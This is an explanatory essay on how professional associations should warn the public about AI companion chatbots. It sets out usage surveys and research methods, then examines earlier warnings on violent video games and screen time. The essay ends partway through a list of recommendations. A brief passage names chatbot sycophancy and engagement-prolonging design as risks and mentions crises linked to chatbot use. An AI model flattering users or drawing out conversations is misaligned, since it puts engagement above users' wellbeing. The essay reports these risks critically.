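# How professional bodies should issue health advisories on AI companions

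## AI companions, professional bodies and what an advisory is

An AI companion is a chatbot designed or used for an ongoing emotional or social relationship, whether as a friend, confidant, romantic partner or, sometimes, a substitute for a counsellor. Since 2025, professional bodies (the associations and colleges that represent scientific and clinical professions) have begun to warn the public about these products. They usually do this through a health advisory, a public statement that warns of a possible health risk and recommends what to do about it. Advisories are not binding, so their effect depends on whether parents, clinicians, companies and lawmakers trust the body that issues them. On AI companions, that body has to base its judgment on research that is new, disputed and quickly out of date.

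### Where one product ends and the other begins

Most current chatbots run on large language models, software that learns patterns from large amounts of text and composes a new reply to each message. Older chatbots picked their replies from a script. The American Academy of Pediatrics, which represents US paediatricians, sorts newer chatbots into two groups. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude serve a wide range of tasks, including homework. AI companions such as Character.AI and Replika are designed to form a lasting emotional connection with the user.

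In practice, the two categories overlap. The Jed Foundation's *AI Can Be a Bridge to Care* describes a survey of more than 1,300 Americans aged 13 to 24. Of those who had used generative AI for their mental health, 69% had used tools not designed for that purpose. Professional bodies also draw the line in different places. The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) groups Character.AI with ChatGPT as general-purpose chatbots, and separates them from "wellness apps" built for stress or emotional well-being. The two associations therefore place Character.AI on opposite sides of the line.

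Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science, which advises the state's legislature, would drop the distinction between companions and other chatbots for policy purposes. Its *AI Chatbots* (2026) traces the risks to the language models themselves and to design features that any chatbot can have, such as sycophancy (a tendency to agree with and flatter the user), a human-like manner, and techniques that prolong a conversation. Lawmakers cannot drop the distinction so easily, because a statute has to specify whom it binds. A bill in the U.S. Senate (2026) excludes customer-service bots, narrow productivity and research tools, and video-game characters that can talk only about the game. According to a California Assembly bill analysis, a trade group has objected that the state's definition of a companion chatbot is too broad and has asked for New York's instead.

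Defining AI companions by use as well as design covers more of what worries clinicians. But the same product then counts as a companion for one person and a spreadsheet helper for another, and a teenager who confides in a homework tool may not realise that a warning about "AI companions" applies to her.

### How many people use them, and for what

Published estimates of AI companion use range from 4% of American adults to 72% of American teenagers. Age explains some of that gap, but much of it comes from differences in what pollsters asked.

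Questions about any use at all produce the largest numbers. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, conducted in February 2026. About half used chatbots, and about a quarter used them daily. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) gives a headline figure of 86% for children aged 9 to 17, but this covers "any type of AI", including the summaries that search engines display. For chatbots alone, the share was 67%. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) cites a figure of 90% from a Jed Foundation survey of some 5,500 students. That sample does not represent the whole country, because the foundation recruited the students through 21 schools and districts already enrolled with it (*JED Releases Preliminary Research on How Teens Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

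Far fewer people use chatbots for emotional support. In the February survey, 10% of adults said they used them "for emotional support or advice" (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). Among adults under 30, the share was one in five (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026). The health-policy organisation KFF (2026) asked a broader question and found that 16% of adults had sought information about their mental health from AI in the past year.

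*AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) provides the best-documented figure for young people. In its November 2025 survey of 1,009 people aged 12 to 21, 19.2% had used a chatbot for advice or help when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that a similar earlier survey had put the share at 13.1%, and that 19.8% of the November sample had received counselling from a mental health professional. RAND describes the earlier survey as a year older, but it took place in February to March 2025, according to Psychiatric News' *More Than One in Eight U.S. Youth Use AI Chatbots*, so the gap was about nine months. Common Sense Media asked more broadly about "discussing feelings or personal problems", and 37% of the children who use AI said yes,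 or roughly 32% of all children in its sample.

Estimates of how many people use chatbots for company depend mostly on how the question is worded. Only 4% of adults told Pew that they used chatbots "for companionship". Rainie and Husser (2026), in *The Rise of AI Companions*, put the figure at 27% of internet-using adults, but they counted everyone who had used AI for any of several social or emotional purposes in the past six months. Two-thirds of daily chatbot users met that test. When the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), the Elon University centre behind the survey, asked these "companion users" whether they considered their chatbot a friend, 31% said yes. That is about 8% of internet-using adults, which is much closer to Pew's 4% than the 27% is.

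The much-quoted figure of 72% comes from Common Sense Media's 2025 survey, *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions*, and counts teenagers who had used an AI companion at least once. Michael Robb of Common Sense Media has presented the definition that respondents saw, which included chatting "about your day, interests, or anything on your mind". About a third of the teenagers had used companions for social interaction or relationships. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), with fieldwork in autumn 2025, found that 16% of those aged 13 to 17 had used chatbots for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice.

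Estimates of romantic use are the least reliable. *Secret Soulmates* (Willoughby, Carroll and colleagues, 2026) reports that 15% of young adults who are dating, engaged or married regularly interact with a chatbot that simulates a romantic partner. It also cites a Gallup survey in which 10% of people aged 18 to 28 did so at least monthly. Among teenagers, the American Academy of Pediatrics puts romantic or flirtatious use of companions at 8%. Futurism reported a figure of 19% for high-school students from a Center for Democracy and Technology survey, but that figure counts students who said that they "or a friend" had had a romantic relationship with a chatbot, so several students could be reporting the same relationship.

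### What different studies can show

Usage figures show how many people a warning would concern, but not whether chatbots harm them. Early research has linked AI use to poorer wellbeing. In the Common Sense Media survey, 54% of children who use AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who use it less than once a month or never. The Jed Foundation found poorer mental health, and more past suicidal thoughts and attempts, among students who turn to AI when distressed. Kayla Anderson, who leads the foundation's research, told NPR that the data cannot show whether AI use contributes to the distress or distressed students seek out AI. Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist at the University of North Carolina, said that preliminary data from other researchers suggest both.

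Both surveys are observational studies, in which researchers record what people already do without assigning them to groups. They are also cross-sectional, meaning that they measure people at a single point in time. A longitudinal study follows the same people over months or years and can show which of two linked things came first, though a third factor, such as trouble at home, may still cause both. The Congressional Research Service report *AI Chatbots as Companions* (Greene-Sanders, 2026) suggests that Congress consider funding such studies.

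A randomised trial deals with the third factor by assigning people by chance to use a chatbot or do something else. The groups then differ at the start only by luck, so a later difference larger than luck would produce is probably an effect of the chatbot. But trials tend to be short and often recruit healthy adults, and no ethics committee would let researchers assign suicidal teenagers to a product that might make them worse.

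The earliest evidence of rare and grave outcomes is usually the case report, a detailed account of what happened to one person. JCOTS cites a *New York Times* count of more than 50 psychological crises associated with chatbot use. Cases like these can reveal a danger that researchers had not thought to ask about in surveys. However, they don't show how often such crises occur, and because about half of American adults use chatbots, some users would have had a crisis anyway.

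An effect size measures how large a difference or relationship is. To compare two groups' average scores on, for example, a loneliness scale, researchers often divide the difference between the averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's scores vary. By a common convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. For a relationship between two measures, the effect size is often a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. Its square is the share of variation the two measures have in common, so a correlation of 0.1 means they share 1% of their variation.

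Researchers often use an odds ratio for yes-or-no outcomes. McBain and colleagues found, after adjusting for other characteristics, that the odds of seeking mental health advice from a chatbot were 2.10 times as high for females as for males. If 13 in 100 males had sought such advice, that odds ratio would imply about 24 in 100 females, which is less than twice the male share.

The same result had a 95% confidence interval of 1.36 to 3.23. The interval shows how precise the estimate is. If researchers repeated a study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference, and this interval is entirely above 1, but it is compatible with either a modest or a large difference. The interval accounts only for chance in who was sampled, so an estimate with a narrow interval can still be wrong because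 of a leading question or a hidden third factor.

### The documents an association can issue

Associations publish several kinds of document about a technology, and the public seldom tells them apart. The documents differ in how much work on the evidence normally goes into them and how much weight they carry afterwards.

| Document | Purpose | Usual evidence method | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
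| Fact sheet | Explain a topic to patients, parents or members | Staff or a few experts summarise existing sources | Information only |
| Health advisory | Warn the public and recommend precautions | Experts read the research and agree on a judgement, often without a formal search or grading | The body's reputation; no legal duty on anyone |
| Position statement | Set out the body's official view, often including what it wants from lawmakers | Experts draft and cite; a board or council approves | Commits the body itself and guides its lobbying |
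| Clinical guideline | Recommend care for patients | A systematic review (a search for all relevant studies by a stated method), then ratings of the evidence and of each recommendation | Not law, but clinicians, insurers and courts may treat it as a benchmark of good care |
| Letter or testimony to lawmakers | Support, oppose or propose legislation | Staff and experts select from existing research and policy | Persuasion only |

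Actual documents can fit more than one of these rows. In its November 2025 advisory, the American Psychological Association tells consumers not to rely on chatbots for psychotherapy, but it also urges federal policymakers to close gaps in oversight and ban chatbots from posing as licensed professionals, which belongs in a position statement. Two months earlier, the psychologist Mitch Prinstein (2025) had presented the association's recommendations for congressional action to the US Senate. The American Academy of Pediatrics' June 2026 advice is an answer to a clinician's question and is close to a fact sheet in form, but a busy paediatrician may well follow it as if it were a guideline.

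The word "advisory" is also confusing in the United States because the Surgeon General issues advisories too. The Surgeon General is a federal official, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, who uses them to draw national attention to urgent public health problems. These advisories carry the government's standing and usually get more news coverage than an association's, but they have no more legal force. The Surgeon General cannot ban a product or order a warning label, and the labels on American cigarettes required an act of Congress. The two also face different pressures, because a Surgeon General serves within an administration and an association answers to its dues-paying members.

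### Interpreters of science, representatives of a profession

Those members give an association much of its competence, because psychologists and paediatricians know the research methods and see patients. In an American Psychological Association survey cited by JCOTS, 35% of psychologists reported that patients had used a chatbot as an additional mental health professional. Clinicians may notice a new problem years before a trial could confirm it, although they mostly see people who are already unwell.

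The same members earn their living from services that chatbots may partly replace. By RAND's figures, about as many young Americans now turn to a chatbot with their problems as to a professional counsellor. The American Psychological Association advises people not to substitute a chatbot for a qualified provider. Its evidence may well justify that advice, but the advice also protects its members' work. The association also asks developers to involve psychologists "throughout the entire development process". This stake in the profession's own work, income and status, known as guild interest, is a conflict that an association has to manage, but it does not prove that the warning is wrong. The association acknowledges in the advisory that care is scarce and that insurance arrangements leave many people without options. But readers outside the profession cannot easily tell whether it wrote a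 given sentence as a health adviser or as its members' representative.

### Warning too late and warning too soon

Use will keep spreading while an association waits for firm evidence. McBain and colleagues collected their data in November 2025 and published in June 2026, which is quick for a medical journal, but the share they were measuring had risen by almost half in the nine months before they collected the data. Of the young people who sought mental health advice from chatbots, 63% had told no one, so parents and doctors are poorly placed to notice problems. JCOTS argues that social media policy lagged behind accumulating evidence of individual harm, and concludes that the observable risks of chatbots already warrant legislation.

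A precautionary warning, issued before anyone has established harm, can also do damage. The American Psychological Association acknowledges that a chatbot may be the only private or safe outlet some young people have. In the Jed Foundation's survey, 65% of those who had used AI for their mental health said they had no one they trusted to turn to. If a warning drives such a person away from the chatbot and no counsellor is available, they may get no help at all, though the association does not yet know whether chatbots help such people. The American Academy of Pediatrics rejects the message "avoid all chatbots" because search engines, social media and games now have chatbots built in, and families are unlikely to comply.

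Overconfidence also damages an association's credibility. Parents who hear that a product is dangerous, and then watch their own child use it without visible harm, have a reason to discount the next warning, which may be the one that matters. An association will also find the harm from warning too little easier to see than the harm from warning too much. A death after a long exchange with a chatbot has an identifiable victim and often leads to a lawsuit, but no one records it when a lonely person follows an association's advice and stops using something that helped.

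## How warnings about violent video games and screen time were made and revised

Two American associations have warned about children's media for long enough that readers can compare their early statements with later research. The American Psychological Association adopted a resolution on violent video games in 2005, replaced it in 2015, and reworded the new version in 2020. The American Academy of Pediatrics advised parents in 1999 to keep children under two away from television, and has rewritten its advice on screens several times since, most recently in January 2026. Both associations eventually backed away from part of their early statements, years after critics had raised the main problems.

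### The 2005 resolution on violent games

By 2005 psychologists had studied television violence for more than four decades, and had done a smaller amount of research on video games. Most of the research on games consisted of laboratory experiments and surveys. In the experiments, researchers randomly assigned people to play a violent or a non-violent game for a short time, then measured a proxy for aggression, such as how loud a blast of noise participants would give an opponent or how much hot sauce they would serve a stranger. In the surveys, researchers asked young people what they played and how they behaved, and correlated the answers.

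The American Psychological Association's *Resolution on Violence in Video Games and Interactive Media* concluded from this literature that violent games increase aggressive behaviour, aggressive thoughts, angry feelings and physiological arousal, and decrease helpful behaviour. The association gave no effect sizes and mentioned no contrary findings. It added, on the basis of learning theory, that games might do more harm than television because players rehearse and repeat violent acts and earn rewards for them. It resolved to press for less violence in games marketed to children, more research funding, lessons in media literacy and a rating system based on content.

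The association cited five works for its list of effects. The psychologist Elizabeth Carll named the resolution's six authors when she spoke for the association in the US Senate (Carll (2006), in *Testimony of Dr. Elizabeth Carll*). They included Craig Anderson, Brad Bushman and Karen Dill, and four of the five works had at least one of those three as an author. They were prominent researchers in a small field, so an association would naturally turn to them. But they were also judging their own studies, and a reader would have had to compare the resolution's authors with those of the cited works to notice.

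The association stated that perpetrators go unpunished in 73% of violent scenes, a figure from a 1996 study of television, but CBS News' *Psychologists Slam Gaming Violence* presented it as a finding about video games and interactive media. The same report said that the president of the games industry's trade group had accused the association of disregarding credible research with contrary findings. The industry had an obvious interest, but independent researchers were also divided. Two days after the association acted, *Kids get aggressive after video games* (Wild, 2005) reported that many of them considered the evidence too mixed to settle the matter, partly because different teams measured aggression differently.

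The resolution had a modest direct effect on policy. Carll told the senators that it had led to formal talks with the board that rates video games, and that the association supported a bill to fund research on children and media. The hearing was about state laws against selling violent games to minors, but the association did not call for such a law in the resolution, nor did Carll in her testimony.

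### How the Supreme Court treated the research

In 2005, California passed a law barring the sale or rental of certain violent games to minors, with a fine of up to $1,000. The games industry sued before the state could enforce it, and the U.S. Supreme Court ended the dispute in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011).

Because the law restricted speech based on its content, the Court applied strict scrutiny, a test that few laws pass. The state had to identify an actual problem and show that restricting speech was necessary to solve it. California conceded that it could not show a direct causal link between violent games and harm to minors, but argued that legislators could predict one from competing studies. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for five of the nine justices, rejected this argument. He wrote that the state bore the risk of uncertainty and that "ambiguous proof will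 not suffice".

Scalia harshly criticized the studies, most of them by Anderson and a few colleagues. At best, he wrote, they showed a correlation between violent entertainment and "minuscule real-world effects", such as children making louder noises in the few minutes after a violent game. In one study, children who had just played a violent game were more likely to complete "explo_e" as "explode" than as "explore". Anderson had testified in a similar lawsuit that the effects of violent games were about as large as those of violent television, and had agreed that researchers found the same effects from Bugs Bunny cartoons and from a picture of a gun. California restricted neither cartoons nor pictures of guns, so the majority doubted that the state was really pursuing the interest it claimed.

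The majority understated the evidence for causation. Scalia quoted a lower court's view that nearly all of the research was correlational, yet some of the results he mocked came from comparisons between children who had played different games. When researchers assign the games at random, such a comparison can show that the violent game caused the louder noise, but not that a child who makes a louder noise in a laboratory is more likely to hurt someone outside it.

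Justice Stephen Breyer dissented and would have upheld the law. With the help of the Court's library, he compiled two appendices of studies on both sides. He said that he, like most judges, lacked the expertise to say who was right, so he relied on associations that had it. He quoted a joint statement from 2000 in which six medical and psychological bodies said that over 1,000 studies "point overwhelmingly to a causal connection" between media violence and aggressive behaviour in some children. He also quoted the 2005 resolution and a 2009 American Academy of Pediatrics policy statement.

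Breyer treated the associations as independent reviewers of a literature he could not judge himself. They were not fully independent in the case of the 2005 resolution, because Anderson, the researcher California relied on most, had helped write it. The joint statement had a different weakness for his purpose. Its 1,000 studies were about media violence in general, and the six bodies had acknowledged that there was less research on games.

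Seven justices voted to strike the law down, but Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts, did so on the narrower ground that it was too vague. Alito also warned against assuming that a new technology is fundamentally the same as an older one. Scalia, writing for the majority, allowed that violent games might be a problem, but not one that California could solve by restricting speech. Meanwhile, the industry's voluntary ratings had begun to work better. In Federal Trade Commission tests cited in the case, nearly 70% of unaccompanied 13- to 16-year-olds could buy games rated for ages 17 and over in 2004, compared with about 20% of under-17s by 2009. The association had campaigned for better ratings, but nothing in the case indicates how much it contributed to the improvement.

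### The open letter and the 2015 task force

In 2013, after the Sandy Hook school shooting had revived the public argument about games, the association appointed a task force to review its position. In response, 228 media scholars, psychologists and criminologists signed an open letter, which the psychologist Christopher Ferguson of Stetson University sent to the association (Ferguson (2013), in *Letter to APA on policy statement on violent media*). They welcomed the review but argued that the association had drawn strong conclusions in 2005 from inconsistent or weak evidence, and that later research had made some of its assertions harder to support.

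The signatories' most useful objection was that earlier meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies into one estimate, had often used raw correlations without adjusting for sex or other differences. Boys play more violent games than girls and are also more aggressive, so playing violent games will correlate with aggression even if the games have no effect. The signatories also suspected that journals favoured positive results and that researchers were stretching laboratory measures to cover violent crime. A weaker argument was that youth violence had fallen to 40-year lows while games spread. They conceded that this could not show that games were responsible for the fall. For the same reason, it could not rule out a small harmful effect hidden by larger forces.

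In the covering note, Ferguson wrote that the signatories urged the association to avoid future "declarative policy statements". The statement they signed was less absolute. In it, they invited the task force to publish something "less conclusive, but certainly more sophisticated". Game Informer's *APA Responds To Aggression Study Criticisms From More Than 200 Psychology Academics* (2015) later described the letter as a complaint about the task force's methods and make-up, but the letter contains no objection to the task force's members.

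The task force worked more systematically than the association had in preparing its 2005 resolution. *Council takes action on diverse priorities* (2015), an article in the association's own magazine, Monitor on Psychology, describes the method. The seven members examined four existing meta-analyses, which covered more than 150 research reports published before 2009. They then reviewed the studies published from 2009 to 2013, scored them for usefulness and pooled the better ones. They concluded that violent games had a "consistent relation" with increases in aggressive behaviour, thoughts and feelings, and with decreases in empathy and helpful behaviour. They found too little evidence to say whether the link extended to criminal violence or delinquency.

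The task force also listed gaps in the research that the 2005 resolution had not mentioned. Researchers had generally not looked for differences between boys and girls, had seldom studied children under 10, and had rarely followed children through their development. The members described games as one risk factor among many and said no single factor consistently leads a person to act violently. In August 2015 the association's council adopted a new resolution based on their report. The council asked game makers to suit their products to players' ages and psychological development, and asked the ratings board to make its ratings reflect the level and type of violence in each game.

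Criticism soon shifted to the panel's membership. The Comic Book Legal Defense Fund's *Experts Pick Apart APA Report on Video Game Violence* (2015) relayed a journalist's finding that at least four of the seven members appeared to have already expressed opinions about the link between violent games and aggression. Two of them, Sherry Hamby and Kenneth Dodge, had signed a brief in *Brown* that endorsed the link. The Fund was not neutral either, since it had also filed a brief in the case. Ferguson made a similar count in HuffPost and added that no member had a record of scepticism. Dodge replied that signing a brief or stating a conclusion does not by itself create a conflict of interest, "certainly not in perpetuity".

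Dodge had a point, because anyone who knows a field well will have reached some conclusions about it, and a rule against prior opinions would leave only novices to serve on the panel. Ferguson's observation about the missing sceptics is harder to answer. More than 200 scholars wrote to the association while the task force was at work, so the association can't have been short of candidates.

### One small effect, two readings

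The two sides disagreed about both the size of the effect and its importance. In a 2010 meta-analysis that Breyer quoted, Anderson and colleagues estimated the correlation between violent games and aggressive behaviour at roughly 0.2. The task force found effects of similar size. If researchers split young people into halves by how much they play, and again by how aggressive they are, a correlation of 0.2 would put about 56 of every 100 heavier players in the more aggressive half, compared with 44 of every 100 lighter players, assuming both measures follow a bell curve.

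Longitudinal studies produce smaller figures. *Metaanalysis of the relationship between violent video game play and physical aggression*, by Prescott, Sargent and Hull, pooled 24 such studies with more than 17,000 participants and adjusted for each child's initial aggression. It reported a coefficient of 0.113 (95% confidence interval 0.098 to 0.128), which means that a child whose violent play was one standard deviation higher would later score about a ninth of a standard deviation higher on physical aggression. *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships*, by Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson (2020), pooled 28 samples of about 21,000 young people and found a correlation of 0.059. In the example above, that would put about 52 heavier players and 48 lighter ones in the more aggressive half.

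The estimates differ partly because analysts pool different studies and judge their quality differently. Anderson's team, for example, gave special standing to studies that met its criteria for "best practices", which included having the comparison group play a game without much violence. *On the reproducibility of meta-analyses* uses that rule as an example of a subjective choice, because researchers disagree about which games count as violent.

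Ferguson and two colleagues then reanalysed the task force's data in *Reexamining the Findings of the American Psychological Association's 2015 Task Force* (2020). They had difficulty reproducing the original result because the task force had included some studies without relevant data and left out many other available studies. They found negligible relationships with aggressive behaviour, small ones with aggressive thoughts and feelings, and stronger ones with desensitisation, a weaker reaction to violence after repeated exposure. Poor research practices and researchers' expectations appeared to have inflated the figures, especially in experiments. Ferguson went further than these findings in the Association for Psychological Science's *Violent Video Games and Aggression*, saying that violent games "do not appear to be linked to aggression", although the paper had still found small links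 with aggressive thoughts and feelings.

Researchers who find harm have offered several defences. *Apples, Oranges, and the Burden of Proof* argues that advertising changes how people think and behave, that people learn social behaviour by watching and practising it, and that nobody has shown why violent games should be an exception. It concludes that the evidence proves, both on the balance of probabilities and beyond reasonable doubt, that violent games make aggressive behaviour more likely. The comparison makes an effect plausible but does not indicate its size, which was a large part of what the critics disputed.

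A second defence explains why some studies found no effect. Kühn, Kugler and colleagues (2018), in *Does playing violent video games cause aggression?*, had adults play the violent game Grand Theft Auto V, a non-violent game or no game for two months, and found no significant increase in aggression. *Why do habitual violent video game players believe in the cathartic effects* cites this among other null results, and points out that when a typical effect is not large, some studies will miss it by chance. This is correct, but it also means that individual null results are weak evidence against the claim. The argument therefore has to rely on pooled estimates, where the two sides disagree about method.

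Much of the remaining dispute is about whether a small effect matters. In Scientific American, one researcher called media violence a risk factor that is neither the biggest nor the smallest but worth paying attention to, while Ferguson considered the effect too small to mean anything. A tiny average effect can matter if millions of children play and a few are especially vulnerable, but neither pooled estimate shows whether the effect is concentrated in such a group. The dispute was still active in June 2026, when Lacko, Machackova and Smahel defended their own longitudinal study, in *Analytical Robustness and Competing Interpretations in Violent Video Game Research*, against a reanalysis by Bushman and a colleague. Bushman had helped to write the first resolution more than 20 years earlier.

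Experts also disagreed about how much consensus there was. Bushman and a co-author reported in a survey that eight in ten media researchers "who have an opinion" believed that violent games increase aggression. Ivory, Colwell and colleagues (2015), in *Manufacturing consensus in a divided field*, pointed out that this figure excluded everyone who had answered "neutral". With them included, 58% agreed that media violence causes aggression, and 35% agreed that it was a major factor in real-life violence. By their account, a 1983 survey had found 82% agreement with a similar statement about television, so opinion seemed to be moving away from consensus.

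### What the 2020 text changed

Ivory and colleagues also objected that researchers shifted between minor aggression and serious violence when discussing harm. Studies that measured aggression with noise blasts and hot sauce repeatedly appeared alongside references to mass shootings, which made the research seem more urgent than its measures justified. A committee of APA Division 46, the association's society for media psychology, drew the same distinction. The committee wrote that whether laboratory studies establish a link with minor aggression was open to reasonable debate, and that the society's members held differing views.

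The 2015 task force had said plainly that it could not connect games to criminal violence, but journalists and politicians cited its resolution to make that connection anyway. International Business Times' *Do Video Games Cause Violence?* reported that the association reviewed the resolution because people were using it as evidence that games cause violent behaviour, "including mass shootings".

In March 2020 the association kept its claim about aggression but stated the claim's limits much more prominently. Stevivor's *No link between violent behaviour and games, psychologists say* quotes the revised finding of a "small, reliable association" between violent video games and aggressive outcomes "such as yelling and pushing". The association's president, Sandra Shullman, said that attributing violence to video games was not scientifically sound and drew attention away from other factors, such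 as a history of violence, a major predictor of future violence. Gamepur quotes the reviewers' statement that "all violence is aggression, but not all aggression is violence".

The revision mostly changed the wording. The evidence on crime had been insufficient in 2015 and remained so. But parents can weigh a risk of "yelling and pushing" more easily than one of "aggressive behaviour", which readers could take to mean anything from slamming a door to a shooting. Even the corrected version was overstated in the other direction. GamesIndustry.biz's *APA reaffirms stance on video games and violent behaviour* reported that the association had reaffirmed "no causal link" between games and violent behaviour, when it had found too little evidence to establish one.

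### Screen time, from age limits to product design

The American Academy of Pediatrics began with less evidence than the psychologists had. In its 1999 policy statement *Media Education*, the Academy told paediatricians to urge parents to avoid television for children under two. It based this advice on research on early brain development, which showed that babies need direct interaction with parents and other caregivers. Very few studies had examined television's effects on infants, so the advice was precautionary, though many parents would have taken it as a research finding.

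For older children, the Academy recommended no more than one to two hours of entertainment media a day. Surveys had linked heavy viewing to excess weight, poor sleep and weaker school results. In a randomised trial published in 2001, which the psychologists cited in 2005, children became less aggressive after a school programme helped them cut down on television and games. Such a trial supports watching less, but it doesn't show where the limit should be. The two-hour limit was a judgement that paediatricians could remember and parents could apply.

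The federal government adopted these limits almost unchanged. Its health goals for the decade to 2020 included getting more children under two to watch no television or videos, and more older children to stay within two hours a day. The two-hour limit, an expert judgement, became an official measure of the nation's health without new evidence to support it.

By 2011 the Academy had more research on infants, and several kinds of study supported caution. In *Media Use by Children Younger Than 2 Years*, it acknowledged that it had based its earlier advice on limited data, but it largely repeated that advice. Toddlers learned less from a video than from a person in the room, and a television left on in the background shortened their play and reduced how much their parents talked to them. Other studies linked early viewing to language delays, although harried parents may both talk less to their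 children and turn on the television more, which could explain some of the link. The 2011 statement dealt mainly with television and videos, although Apple had released the iPad the year before.

The paediatrician Dimitri Christakis, who had published some of the research on infant viewing, argued in *JAMA Pediatrics* in 2014 that evidence about television may not apply to tablets, because tablets respond to a child's touch. He thought limited use of interactive media was acceptable before the age of two, but admitted that this was an opinion given without good data.

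The Academy loosened its advice in 2016. It still discouraged screens before 18 months but made an exception for video calls, which let a baby interact with a real person. From 18 to 24 months, it advised parents who wanted to introduce media to choose high-quality programmes and watch with the child. It limited children aged two to five to one hour a day of high-quality programmes, and replaced the universal two-hour limit for older children with a plan that each family would draw up.

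Outside researchers then tested the remaining limits. Andrew Przybylski and Netta Weinstein analysed interviews with nearly 20,000 American parents of children aged two to five, and found no good support for a one-hour or two-hour limit once they accounted for family income, parents' education and similar differences. They measured well-being as parents reported it, including curiosity and attachment, but not sleep, weight or language, so the result weakens only one of the arguments for a limit. In 2019 Britain's Royal College of Paediatrics and Child Health declined to set any hourly limit because it considered the evidence too weak. Instead, it gave families questions to ask, such as whether screens interfered with sleep.

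In January 2026 the Academy changed the subject of its advice as well as the wording. *Digital Ecosystems, Children, and Adolescents* (Munzer, Parga-Belinkie, Milkovich et al., 2026) states that children's media use cannot be understood through individual behaviour or screen limits alone. The accompanying technical report of the same title (2026) calls screen time "just the tip of the iceberg" of what families experience, with company incentives, public policy and the communities in which children live beneath it.

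The change makes sense because a time limit treats an hour on a video call with a grandmother the same as an hour of autoplaying clips, although the Academy has reason to think that they affect a child differently. A limit also puts the whole burden on parents, even though companies decide whether the next video starts automatically. According to the American Academy of Pediatrics (2026), most platforms are designed to increase engagement and profit, and keeping users online for as long as possible can disrupt children's sleep, learning, physical health and mood.

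The Academy now gives families five things to consider, the "5 Cs": the individual child, the content, whether the child uses media to calm down, what media use crowds out, and how the family communicates about it. It says companies should turn off autoplay by default, stop targeting advertising at minors and give child-safety teams real power. It also calls on lawmakers to fund child-centred programmes such as those of PBS Kids, which it says have the strongest evidence of benefit, and to invest in libraries, childcare and paid parental leave.

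Campaigners for regulation welcomed the new approach. The 5Rights Foundation's *Paediatricians press for age-appropriate design* presents it as part of a growing consensus that online harm comes from product design and not only from parents' lapses. Gallagher (2026), in *AAP Guidance on Kids and Today's Digital Ecosystem*, wrote that the Academy had left screen-time recommendations behind "years ago". That is true for older children, but the 2016 advice kept a one-hour limit for those aged two to five.

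The broader advice is harder to test. Przybylski and Weinstein could check a one-hour limit against survey data, but they couldn't do the same for "media crowding out other activities", because each family will judge differently whether that is happening. The Academy has also mixed findings about children's media with proposals such as paid parental leave, which has its own merits but depends on much wider evidence. Short-video apps and chatbots reached children during the decade between the Academy's two most recent statements. The Academy published its separate advice on chatbots five months after the newer statement.

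### How Elson and colleagues scored 24 statements

The video game and screen-time statements share several faults. *Do Policy Statements on Media Effects Faithfully Represent the Science?*, by Elson, Ferguson and colleagues, examined how common those faults were. They published it in 2019 as members of a standing committee of the American Psychological Association's Division 46. According to Carll, the same division had led the effort to adopt the 2005 resolution.

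The committee searched Google Scholar and ran targeted web searches for public statements on media effects by bodies that represent scholars or clinicians. The 24 statements it found covered media violence, screen time, sexual content and media effects in general, and the oldest dated from the early 1990s. The Association for Psychological Science's *AMPPS Review Shows Shortcomings in Policy Statements* reports that the committee members divided into subgroups and scored each type of statement on a common rubric. Its seven headings were citation bias, false consistency, lack of clarity or transparency, overgeneralisation, exaggeration, insulation and non-credible sources.

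| Fault | What it means | Statements affected |
|---|---|---|
| False consistency | Presenting the evidence as more uniform than it is | 22 of 24 |
| Citation bias | Citing supporting studies and omitting contrary ones | 19 of 24 |
| Exaggeration | Claiming effects on public health or society without noting how small the measured effects are | 19 of 24 |
| Overgeneralisation | Applying results far beyond the setting of the original research | 15 of 24 |

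Only one of the 24 statements mentioned that scholars in the field held different views. Most gave little detail or supporting data. In most cases, scholars with an interest and expertise in the subject wrote the statement as a committee within the organisation. Ferguson said the errors tended to make media sound "scarier" than the data could justify, though he did not accuse the associations of bad faith.

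Five of the ten reviewers, Elson, Ferguson, James Ivory, Dana Klisanin and Patrick Markey, had already taken a side in the dispute by signing the 2013 open letter, and Ferguson had chaired the committee (Ferguson, Klisanin and colleagues). The Association for Psychological Science notes that the authors do not always agree about media effects, but that only partly solves the problem. To score a statement for false consistency, a reviewer must first decide how consistent the evidence is, and these five had taken a public position on that question. The finding that 23 statements did not mention scholarly disagreement is more reliable, because anyone can check it by reading them. A repeat of the review in which people from both camps scored the statements separately and then compared results would be more informative than either camp's verdict.

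The nine recommendations are useful even if one disagrees with the scores. They cover how to describe evidence accurately, but not how much evidence an association needs before issuing a warning. The histories of the video game and screen time warnings show what following each recommendation would have meant in practice.

1. Acknowledge disconfirming data. The psychologists' association mentioned no contrary findings in 2005, although journalists were already reporting a divided field.
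2. Focus on the magnitude of effects. Readers who know that an effect is small, and that it involves yelling and pushing, can decide for themselves how much to worry.
3. Acknowledge the limitations of research methods. A statement based on noise blasts should explain what a noise blast can and cannot represent, and one based on surveys should explain that boys both play more violent games and behave more aggressively.
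4. Solicit balanced views. The association could have added a known sceptic to the 2015 task force, and would have had a stronger reply to its critics if that person had signed the report.
5. Avoid secondary sources. Associations that rely on one another's summaries can make a single body of research look like several independent judgements. Breyer's string of quotations from professional bodies had that effect.
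6. Distinguish scientific statements from advocacy statements. In 2026 the paediatricians could have published their account of how media affect children separately from their case for paid parental leave.
7. Release fewer statements. An association that speaks less often has less to keep up to date. The price is silence on products that parents are already asking about, and companies will gladly supply their own answers.
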